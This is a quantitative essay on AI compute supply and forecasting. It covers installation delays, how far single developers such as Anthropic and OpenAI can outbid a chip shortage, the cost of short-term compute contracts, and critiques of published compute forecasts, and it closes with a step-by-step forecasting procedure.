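The gap between sale and installation adds to the delay. When sales are growing quickly, much of a year's total comes near the end of the year. Companies sold about 34 percent of 2025's compute in the last quarter and 63 percent in the second half. If installation takes three months, about a third of the year's purchases were not yet running at the end of December, and nearly two thirds were not if it takes six months.

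Because of these delays, a financial shock would also take time to affect compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding. If the fall in AI shares made this harder, they would probably cut new sites first, because they have already paid for part of the ones under construction. In the example, the company starts no new sites in year 4 but still adds 2 gigawatts that year and 4 gigawatts the year after.

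## Can one AI developer outbid the shortage?

In May 2026, when cloud companies had little left to rent, Anthropic secured more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs for delivery within the month. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that it rented them from SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Colossus 1 data centre. The GPUs were already running, so the deal didn't require any new chips. Anthropic paid SpaceX enough to give them up.

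### Why supply is more elastic for one buyer

When factories can't make more chips, a developer can still outbid other buyers for new ones, rent machines that others are using, or move its own machines from serving customers to training. Outbidding and renting only take compute from other users.

How much a developer can get this way depends on its size. Let *s* be its share of the world's compute, *e* the supply elasticity for the whole industry, and *d* the percentage by which other users cut their use when the price rises by one percent. Then

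> supply elasticity for one developer = (e + (1 − s) × d) ÷ s

Suppose total supply is fixed, so *e* is 0, and *d* is 0.5. If a developer with 10 percent of the world's compute pushes the price up by 1 percent, other users release 0.45 percent of the world's compute. That is 4.5 percent of what the developer already has, so its elasticity is 4.5. The same release would mean much less to a larger developer, and a larger developer also has fewer other users to take compute from:

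| Developer's share | Elasticity it faces | Extra compute from 10% more spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.5 | 8.1% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 0.125 | 1.1% |

The value of *d* is illustrative. Long contracts probably lower it in the short run, because a user with a cheap contract has little reason to give up chips. The table also assumes that the developer pays the higher price on all its compute.

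If two developers with 10 percent each raise their budgets together, the 20 percent row applies to them, because neither gives up chips to the other. This may already have happened. In May, Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of that year's rise in GPU rental prices.

### How much compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The total was probably still under half with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI included. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that choose ads and videos used much of the rest.

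The OpenAI estimate is the firmest, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this power into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, which gives about 1.7 million. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the market price of a GPU-hour, gives 1.6 million.

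For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate could be biased, but a total above 1 million H100-equivalents is plausible because Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held about 470,000 by itself.

Google and Meta own their chips, but it is hard to work out how many their AI labs use. Google said about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Part of the rest runs search, advertising and other products. Outside analysts thought Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025.

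Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in September. The last two columns below divide them by the world's operating compute, 16 or 12 million H100-equivalents depending on whether installation takes three months or six:

| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
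| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% | 51% |

If installation takes six months, the five developers together account for about half. The figures in that column are probably a little too high, because slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer of their own chips running.

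### How long the headroom lasts

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock grew. Epoch AI worked out what would happen if this continued. Two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

> share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^t

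The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84 percent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80 percent. The same assumptions also show how much of each year's new compute the two developers would need, ignoring chips that wear out:

| Year | Two developers' share of all compute | Their share of that year's new compute | Growth of everyone else's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
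| Start | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3-fold |

In this example, everyone else's compute still grows, but more slowly, so nobody has to give up chips. But by the third year the two developers take more than half of all new compute. To get it, they would have to outbid Google and Meta, which also want chips for their own AI models, and many smaller buyers who already have contracts. In the sixth year, fourfold growth would require 112 percent of the world's compute. From then on, the two developers' compute can grow no faster than the total supply.

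The timing is sensitive to the growth rates. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the two developers' share would take longer to double, at 3.6 years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales have since 2024, their share would double in a year and a half. If all five developers in the earlier table grew fourfold a year from a combined 38 percent, their share would reach 100 percent in a little over three years.

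Spending figures from November 2026 suggest that Anthropic is growing even faster than the example assumes. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown only about 70 percent a year.

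If each dollar had kept buying 49 percent more performance every year, spending four times as much would have bought six times as much compute. Anthropic probably got less than that in 2026 because it bought so much at short notice.

### What buying late cost Anthropic

Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had too little compute to keep up and limited how much customers could use its models.

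Under the May agreement, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports. The full fee comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's total compute bill for 2025.

Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, but the price per chip is unclear. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, when a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.40 an hour. But the deal also includes part of the newer Colossus 2, and neither company has said how much. At $2.40 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 710,000 H100-equivalents for a year, so Anthropic would be paying no premium if Colossus 2 supplied the other 410,000.

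Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 is better evidence that buying late was expensive. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $5.0 billion of the compute delivered in the third quarter came under short-term commitments and "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. This was about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

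*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute and on $2 billion of charges for an employee donation programme. Without those charges it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so expensive compute was not the only cause.

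The filing doesn't give the size of the premium, but even a modest one is enough to explain the loss:

| Premium over long-term price | Extra cost in the quarter |
| --- | --- |
| 13% | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | $1.7 billion |
| 100% | $2.5 billion |

Paying the premium may still have been a good decision. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, and it could not have served all its customers without more compute. But dividing its third-quarter spending by the long-term price would overestimate how much compute Anthropic had.

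### Long contracts and short ones

Anthropic's long contracts are cheaper but slower. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

| | TPU lease | SpaceX rental, as agreed in May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 5 years | to May 2029, but either side can end it early |
| Delivery | about 16 stages over more than a year | Colossus 1 within a month |
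| Cost | $34.5 billion of debt, which the lease payments repay | $1.25 billion a month |
| Notice to leave | no short-notice exit reported | 90 days |

Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6 percent interest takes about $8.2 billion a year. Google's existing TPUs provide about 1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so the equipment would cost roughly $0.95 per H100-equivalent per hour. Buildings, electricity and other companies' profits add to that, but they would have to exceed the equipment cost to bring the total to $2.40.

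A developer can't simply sign long contracts for everything it might need, because it has to pay even if customers leave. It should commit to an extra unit of compute if

> chance of needing it > long-term price ÷ short-term price

The chance of needing the compute has to be above two thirds if short-term compute carries a 50 percent premium, but one half is enough if the premium is 100 percent. The rule assumes that unused compute is worthless and that short-term compute is always available. If the developer can sublet compute it doesn't need, or fears that it will find none to rent, it should commit at a lower chance.

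Anthropic has since committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to its filing. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of it falls due before the end of 2030. That averages $105 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, so weaker demand would quickly squeeze its margins.

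Long contracts don't guarantee delivery either. About $214 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a provider finding the money to build. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4 billion of that sum before October 2027, so most of this capacity can't replace its short-term compute in the coming year.

SpaceX could take its chips back sooner. By November its two agreements with Anthropic were worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement starting in January 2027, and the other starting in March. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX might need the compute back. If it does, Anthropic would have to find a replacement in a market with few large clusters to rent.

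### Larger training runs without new chips

A developer can also make its largest training run bigger by giving it a larger share of the compute it already has:

> growth of the largest run = growth of total compute × growth of the run's share

This ignores changes in the length of the run. A developer has room to give its largest run a bigger share of its compute, because that run normally uses only a small part. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and half for research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

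Suppose the largest training run gets 10 percent of a developer's compute, experiments get 40 percent and customers get 50 percent. The developer wants the run to grow fourfold a year, but its total compute grows only 2.5-fold. The run's share then has to grow 1.6-fold a year, from 10 percent to 16, 26 and 41 percent. If customers keep their 50 percent, experiments fall from 40 percent to 9 percent by the third year. In the fourth year the run would need 66 percent, so the developer would have to take compute away from customers. Once the run's share stops rising, the run grows only as fast as total compute.

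Taking compute from customers is expensive. If Anthropic used half of its compute for customers and moved a tenth of its total from serving them to training, it would lose a fifth of its serving capacity. At its third-quarter revenue, this could reduce revenue by up to $3.4 billion a quarter, and Anthropic needs that money to pay for its compute contracts. Developers may also have no control over the chips that cloud companies use to offer their models, so they couldn't move that compute to training.

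Other ways of freeing compute cost less. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, so chips that serve customers during the day can do other work at night. Better hardware for serving also helps. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while peak compute grew 2.6 times. At that ratio, a developer could serve the same number of agents with 57 percent of the peak compute it needed before, but the number of agents grew quickly in 2026.

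OpenAI gave a smaller share of its compute to research and training in 2025 than in 2024. If that share fell from 60 to 50 percent (the 60 is invented), research and training compute grew 3.3-fold while OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold. A developer with fast-growing sales can therefore buy far more compute and still increase its training runs by less than one would expect from its spending.

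## How should compute projections account for supply and margins?

Some published compute forecasts leave out chip supply, some forecast chip production instead of spending, and one assumes that fast growth is more expensive.

### Models that start from spending

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), often called the biological anchors report, estimates when developers will have enough compute to train AI that transforms the economy, using the human brain as a guide to how much they need. Epoch AI's introduction to the report lists better algorithms, cheaper computation and a greater willingness to spend as the three trends that determine how much compute developers will have, but it doesn't list production capacity.

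Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) builds on Cotra's work and summarises her growth rates. In her best guess, spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1 percent of US GDP, and then grows 3 percent a year. Compute per dollar also doubles every two and a half years until it approaches a maximum. Neither trend includes a rise in chip prices when developers spend more.

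This omission did little harm at the scale Cotra had in mind. Davidson says Cotra's projections are in line with about $4 billion for the largest run in 2030, while buyers spent $60 billion on accelerators in the last quarter of 2025. A $4 billion run would hardly affect the price of chips. The omission matters more now that the cost of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, compared with 1.3 in Cotra's forecast.

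A reader objects in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that chip factories also become more expensive with each generation. If both trends continued, the world would be spending its entire GDP on factories by about 2080. That is too far away to affect a three-year forecast, but it shows that the price-performance trend depends on somebody paying for new factories.

Some recent models also leave supply out. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, has a mass-adoption scenario in which video volume grows 60-fold over 2026–2030 and the number of GPUs grows with it. The study acknowledges that it doesn't model supply constraints. Sixty-fold growth over five years is about 2.3-fold a year, slower than the recent growth of total compute, so the scenario isn't absurd. But the extra GPUs would need packaging and memory, and AI chips already use almost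 all of the supply of both.

### Davidson counts chips

Davidson's model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The median estimate is three years, according to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The estimate depends partly on how quickly the world can make chips.

Davidson assumes that once governments and companies recognise AI's economic potential, production will limit the world's compute more than willingness to pay. He therefore treats "dollars spent on compute" as the number of chips, and "compute per dollar" as the performance of each chip. He estimates the growth in the number of chips from three comparisons:

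| Comparison | Observed growth rate | Range he takes from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time needed to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

The midpoints of the last column average 22 percent, a continuous growth rate that gives 1.25 times as many chips after a year. Davidson calls the estimates in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

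The largest training run grows faster at first because its share of the world's compute also grows, at a continuous rate of about 75 percent a year. Combined with growth in the number of chips, this makes the run grow 2.6-fold a year. Davidson thinks the share can realistically reach at most about 10 percent of a year's world compute. After that, growth in the number of chips makes the run grow only 1.25-fold a year, before counting any gains from better chips.

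Davidson explicitly ignores the effect of demand on the price of a given chip, so his model can't show how much the chips would cost or how many a particular budget would buy. His forecast of quantity isn't affected, because he never divides a budget by a price.

Chip production has so far grown much faster than Davidson's forecast of 1.25-fold a year. TSMC's CoWoS capacity nearly doubled in 2025, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Davidson anticipated one reason for this, suspecting that the AI chip market was growing by displacing other chips, which can't continue once AI has most of the wafers. His 1.25 is close to the 1.2 that Dwarkesh Patel attributes to new factories, so it may be a better forecast for the end of the decade than for 2023 to 2026.

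### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and output since

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It based its chip forecast on packaging and HBM, which it considered the main constraints, and projected that GPU die production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

Epoch AI adjusted revenue forecasts to account for rising prices. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50 percent a year, and investors expected its operating margin to keep rising by 5 percentage points a year. Epoch AI therefore estimated that the number of chips would grow about 35 percent a year. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the margin rises from 45 to 50 percent and costs stay the same, the price rises 10 percent, and dividing 1.5 by 1.1 gives volume growth of about 36 percent.

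Packaging has grown somewhat faster than TSMC's plans at the time implied. The middle column below starts with the capacity that Epoch AI reported for the end of 2024 and adds the 60 percent a year that TSMC had announced:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month, plans as of 2024 | Later estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | about 54,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
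| 2026 | about 87,000 | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) |

Total compute has also grown near the top of the forecast range. If the number of chips grows 30 to 100 percent a year and performance per chip grows 1.4-fold, compute grows 1.8- to 2.8-fold. The compute sold each quarter has grown 2.5- to 2.9-fold a year since the start of 2024.

For 2030, Epoch AI's median forecast was that a single developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range of 20 to 400 million. It assumed that one lab would own 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips and use about 80 percent of them for training. With a 25 percent share, training at that lab would get a fifth of the world's compute. The table shows how fast the world's total would have to grow from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025:

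| H100-equivalents for one lab's training | World total needed | Growth needed per year to the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 100 million | 1.4-fold |
| 100 million | 500 million | 1.9-fold |
| 400 million | 2 billion | 2.5-fold |

The world's stock tripled in 2025, so growth could slow considerably and still reach the median.

The assumption about shares has proved less accurate. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025 and used about half of it to serve customers. Even if all the rest had gone to one training run, that run would have had 5 to 8 percent of the world's compute, not the assumed 20 percent. At 6 percent, a run would get 30 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 500 million.

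Epoch AI was right that packaging and memory would limit output in 2024 and 2025. It thought AI chips might eventually dominate TSMC's most advanced production, but its main forecast excluded that possibility and put their share of leading-edge wafers at about 20 percent. By 2026, AI accounted for nearly 60 percent of N3 wafers, though N3 is only part of leading-edge production.

The study projected that power would become a constraint before chips. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists energy and data as examples of bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. But in 2026 buyers were competing for wafers and memory, so a compute forecast that accounts only for the power supply could be too high.

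### AI 2027 and a slower successor

The AI 2027 forecast put the world's AI compute at 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on that forecast but projects slower growth because of supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography. In the scenario, annual growth falls from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031. Total compute rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the number of H100-equivalents would grow faster than the number of gigawatts.

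The forecast then compares this total with how many chips lithography machines could produce. Using Dylan Patel's estimate, it assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If used only for AI, they could make enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. Half of that capacity would supply 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast requires.

That check can rule out a forecast that is far too high, but it can't show that memory makers and packaging firms will keep up. Like Patel's estimate, it depends heavily on the assumed speed of the machines.

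Europe 2031 also treats the world's total compute separately from each region's share. It assumes that chipmakers are already producing at close to full capacity, so a European programme to triple the continent's share to 15 percent adds nothing to the world total. About nine percentage points of the gain come from the United States and most of the rest from China. This is a sensible assumption for a single large buyer when factories are full, though early orders from the programme could lead suppliers to build more by 2031.

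### GATE's adjustment costs

*GATE* makes compute more expensive when the world's stock grows quickly. In slightly simplified notation, its equation is

> total cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

*Q* is the existing stock of compute and *H* is how much compute a dollar buys at the normal price. *I* is what each year's new compute would cost at that price. The timescale *a* is two years and the exponent *χ* is 4.

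The equation is easier to read with *x* for the new compute each year as a fraction of the existing stock, which is *I* × *H* ÷ *Q*. Dividing the total cost by the normal cost then gives

> cost relative to the normal price = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

When *x* is close to zero, this ratio is close to 1, so slow growth costs the normal price. The timescale determines how fast the stock can grow before costs rise noticeably. At two years, that rate is about half the stock per year. The exponent determines how steeply costs rise after that. The table shows the result for *GATE*'s default values:

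| New compute in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost, relative to normal | Cost of the last unit, relative to normal | Extra compute from doubling the spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 66% |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 | 36% |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 28% |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | 24% |

The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. These factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. *GATE* allows a range of one to four years. The exponent is a judgement. *GATE* uses 2 for ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and between 3 and 5 for chips, because it assumes that chip costs rise much more steeply.

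One example in *GATE*'s parameter table doesn't match the equation. In the example, a company invests an amount equal to the value of its whole stock in one year, with a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2, and adjustment costs consume around 70 percent of the investment. The equation gives about 27 percent, so the example's figure may be the share that remains rather than the share lost.

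The default values are far too steep for 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, as in the bottom row of the table, yet buyers got 81 percent more performance per dollar at the end of the year than at the start. Keeping the average cost of such growth below 1.5 times the normal price would require a timescale of about seven weeks.

The mismatch probably has two causes. The equation applies the same penalty to all growth, although suppliers had prepared years earlier for much of the growth in 2025. It also counts better designs as expansion. If a new chip does twice as much arithmetic with the same wafers, *x* doubles and the equation raises the cost, even though no factory has to produce more. A forecaster could avoid both problems by applying the curve only to growth beyond what suppliers have planned for and what better designs provide.

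*GATE* doesn't model vendor margins either, because it has a single planner who invests on behalf of everyone. Its starting price is what customers pay for an H100, which includes Nvidia's profit, and only hardware research can improve it. So a price war between chip designers can't add compute in the model. *GATE*'s adjustment cost also differs from scarcity rent, because the extra spending is used up rather than becoming profit for a company in the supply chain.

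### Romeo Dean's formula without prices

Romeo Dean, who wrote the AI 2027 compute forecast, proposed a formula that leaves out prices altogether:

> training compute = performance per square millimetre × area of AI chips produced × share used in the run × training time

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 800 square millimetres, or 1.25 × 10¹² per square millimetre. Factories make 10 billion square millimetres of these chips, enough for 12.5 million, and one run uses 2 percent of them, or 250,000 chips, for 100 days. At 40 percent utilisation, a factor that has to be added to the formula, the run performs about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A $10 billion budget at $40,000 per chip buys the same number of chips and so gives the same result. A change in Nvidia's margin would affect only the spending calculation, not Dean's.

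Dean suggested the formula in an exchange with Vladimir Nesov. Nesov expected training compute to grow 3.55-fold a year while funding was rising, and then to slow to 1.4-fold, the growth in price-performance, when funding stopped rising. Dean was concerned that this method depended on chip designers' profit margins. His own estimates were:

| Annual growth in | Next three years | After the slowdown |
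| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance per area | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| Chip area produced | 1.65 | 1.3 |
| Share used in the largest run | 1.5 | 1 |
| Training compute | 3.3 | 1.56 |

Dean and Nesov almost agreed about the next few years but disagreed about what would follow. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow once AI had used up the spare capacity on TSMC's leading-edge lines, but to continue as TSMC built new factories. He suspected that Nesov's forecast was lower because it held margins fixed, whereas Dean expected them to collapse as investment slowed.

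Nesov replied that lower margins couldn't explain much of the difference. At 1.4-fold a year, compute takes about 22.5 years to grow 2,000-fold. If competition removed 60 percent of the cost of a training system, which he considered the maximum, compute would reach that level only 2.8 years sooner. Dean accepted that margins weren't the whole explanation and wondered whether Nesov's assumption of flat investment was too low.

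Nesov then compared the largest projects of the dot-com boom, which cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the roughly $80 billion a year that a large cloud company could now spend. The comparison suggested that budgets would keep growing in the long run, but only by about 1.1-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 for price-performance gives 1.54, almost the same as Dean's 1.56. Nesov and Dean agreed that growth of about 1.55-fold a year was plausible from 2028 to 2045, though Nesov expected a slump in the early 2030s followed by a recovery.

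The agreement between Nesov and Dean is weak evidence for their number, because Nesov raised his estimate after seeing Dean's and both men were multiplying rough guesses. Another participant pointed out that if spending on chips stops growing, spending on chip research probably will too. Chips would then improve more slowly, which would lower both forecasts.

Dean's estimate for the next few years, that chip area will grow 1.65-fold a year, is easier to test. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is on course to grow 1.63-fold a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026. The two rates are very close, but this is partly luck because packaging capacity and chip area measure different things.

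Nesov's remaining objection was that world production is of little use for predicting how much a single company will spend, unless that company takes an extreme share of it. This is fair for a small buyer but less convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already use a large share of the world's AI compute.

### A supply check

Suppose a forecaster expects the industry's spending to grow 2.5-fold a year and price-performance to keep growing 1.49-fold. The simple formula multiplies the two and gives 3.7-fold growth in compute. Now suppose factories can increase the compute they deliver only 2.5-fold a year, counting both extra chips and better ones:

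| Year | Simple formula | What factories can deliver | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 13.9 | 6.3 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 51.7 | 15.6 | 3.3 times |

If buyers spend the whole budget, spending and compute both grow 2.5-fold, so price-performance must stay flat. Chips still improve, but their prices rise in proportion.

Alternatively, Nvidia and the other vendors could keep prices on trend and leave orders unfilled. Actual spending would then grow 1.68-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). A third of the planned budget would go unspent in the first year, and 70 percent in the third. The amount of compute is the same in both cases, but a forecaster who also predicts Nvidia's revenue needs to know which case applies.

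Real supply isn't completely fixed. Let capacity be what suppliers would deliver at the trend price, and demand be what the budget would buy at that price. The supply equation then gives

> compute = capacity × (demand ÷ capacity)^(e/(1+e))

With an elasticity *e* of 0.25, compute grows 2.7-fold a year, and the simple formula overestimates compute by a factor of 2.6 after three years. With an elasticity of 1, the overestimate is a factor of 1.8.

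The size of the correction depends mostly on the spending forecast. If spending grows only 70 percent a year, as the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure does, the simple formula gives exactly what the factories in the example can deliver, so it needs no correction. The big errors come from assuming that the whole industry's spending grows as fast as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### A margin check

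Nvidia's products make up 44 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt Blackwell data centre. If competition reduced the margin on them from 75 to 50 percent, a dollar would buy 1.28 times as much compute. Of every $100 spent on the data centre, $44 pays for Nvidia's products, which cost $11 to make. At a 50 percent margin they would sell for $22, reducing the total to $78 (100 ÷ 78 = 1.28).

At the trend of 49 percent a year, price-performance takes a little over seven months to improve by that much. The result varies with the vendor's share of the total cost:

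| Vendor's share of cost | Gain if the margin falls to 50% | Months of trend | Gain if the margin falls to zero | Months of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24% (Nvidia's sales in cloud companies' capex) | 1.14 | 4 | 1.22 | 6 |
| 44% (Blackwell site) | 1.28 | 7 | 1.49 | 12 |
| 59% (Vera Rubin site, Nvidia's estimate) | 1.42 | 10–11 | 1.79 | 18 |

Even if Nvidia sold its Blackwell products at cost, buyers would gain only about one year of normal progress. These time estimates are approximate because the 49 percent annual trend covers only chips. If the cost of compute in a complete data centre improves more slowly, the same cut in margin equals more months of progress. At 40 percent a year, for example, the fall to a 50 percent margin equals about nine months.

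The gain also happens only once. If the margin fell steadily over three years, the decline would add about 9 percent a year to the growth of price-performance during those years and nothing afterward. While factories are full, a lower margin would give the industry as a whole almost no additional compute.

### Counting the same change twice

A price-performance trend already includes any change in margins during the years it covers. Suppose price-performance grew 49 percent a year for three years, or 3.3-fold in total, and that falling margins contributed a factor of 1.28. Better designs and cheaper manufacturing then account for the remaining factor of 2.6, or 37 percent a year. The table shows what happens when a forecaster extends the 49 percent trend for another three years:

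| What happens to margins next | True gain | Trend alone | Trend plus a separate margin gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They stay the same | 2.6 | 3.3 | – |
| They fall by as much again | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Extending the past trend in compute per dollar is right only if margins keep falling at the same pace, which they can't do forever. The extended trend already includes that future fall, so adding a separate gain for lower margins counts it twice.

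In Epoch AI's price-performance data, the low procurement prices of the TPU v6e and Trainium2 raised average performance per dollar by about 6 percent at the end of 2025. A forecaster who extends the trend in these data and then adds savings from a shift to in-house chips would count part of those savings twice.

The H100 raises a similar problem because its price fell while its design stayed the same. Lower margins, lower manufacturing costs or both could explain the drop, and Nvidia doesn't publish what each chip costs to make. A forecaster can't assume that the whole 49 percent comes from technology.

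If memory makers raise their margins during a shortage, a trend in compute per dollar that covers those years will understate how quickly the hardware is improving, and the price of compute could fall quickly when the shortage ends. Forecasters can also count a shortage twice, by limiting compute to what factories can make and then reducing it again because chips cost more. The production limit already includes the effect of the higher price.

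### A procedure for forecasters

The steps below use 2027 as an example. The inputs are rough, and a forecaster should replace them as better ones appear.

1. Decide whether the forecast is for the world or for one developer, and make the spending figure match the price. If the price covers only the chip, leave out buildings and power. Allow three to six months between the sale of a chip and its first use.
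2. Calculate how much compute the budget would buy at the trend price. If spending on accelerators grows 70 percent and price-performance 49 percent, demand grows 2.5-fold.
3. Estimate what factories can deliver without using any prices. For wafers, HBM and packaging separately, multiply the growth in what AI chips will get by the growth in performance per unit, and keep the lowest result. TSMC's planned 60 percent increase in packaging and Dean's 1.35 for performance per area give 2.2-fold growth. AI's share of N3 wafers should rise from about 60 to 86 percent. With 1.2-fold growth in total wafers and the same 1.35, that gives 2.3-fold. Memory could be lower than both, but no HBM maker has published enough to calculate it.
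4. If demand is below capacity, keep the simple formula. If it is above, use the equation with an elasticity of about 0 to 0.3. With capacity growth of 2.2 and an elasticity of 0.25, compute grows about 2.3-fold, so the simple formula is about 12 percent too high. If spending grew 2.5-fold instead, compute would grow only 2.4-fold, and the simple formula would be about 50 percent too high.
5. Divide the growth in spending by the growth in compute to find the implied change in price. With 70 percent more spending, a unit of compute becomes about 25 percent cheaper, compared with 33 percent on the trend. If vendors are unlikely to charge the implied price, lower the spending forecast, because some orders will go unfilled.
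6. Add a gain from lower margins only if factories have spare capacity and the price trend doesn't already include it. Add it once, and don't extend it into later years.
7. For a single developer, multiply the world total by its expected share, and check that the shares of all developers and other users add up to no more than 100 percent. For its largest training run, also multiply by the fraction of its compute that the run will get.
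8. Repeat the calculation with low and high values for capacity, elasticity and spending. If the results differ mainly because of capacity, better data on HBM and N3 wafers will improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the budget.
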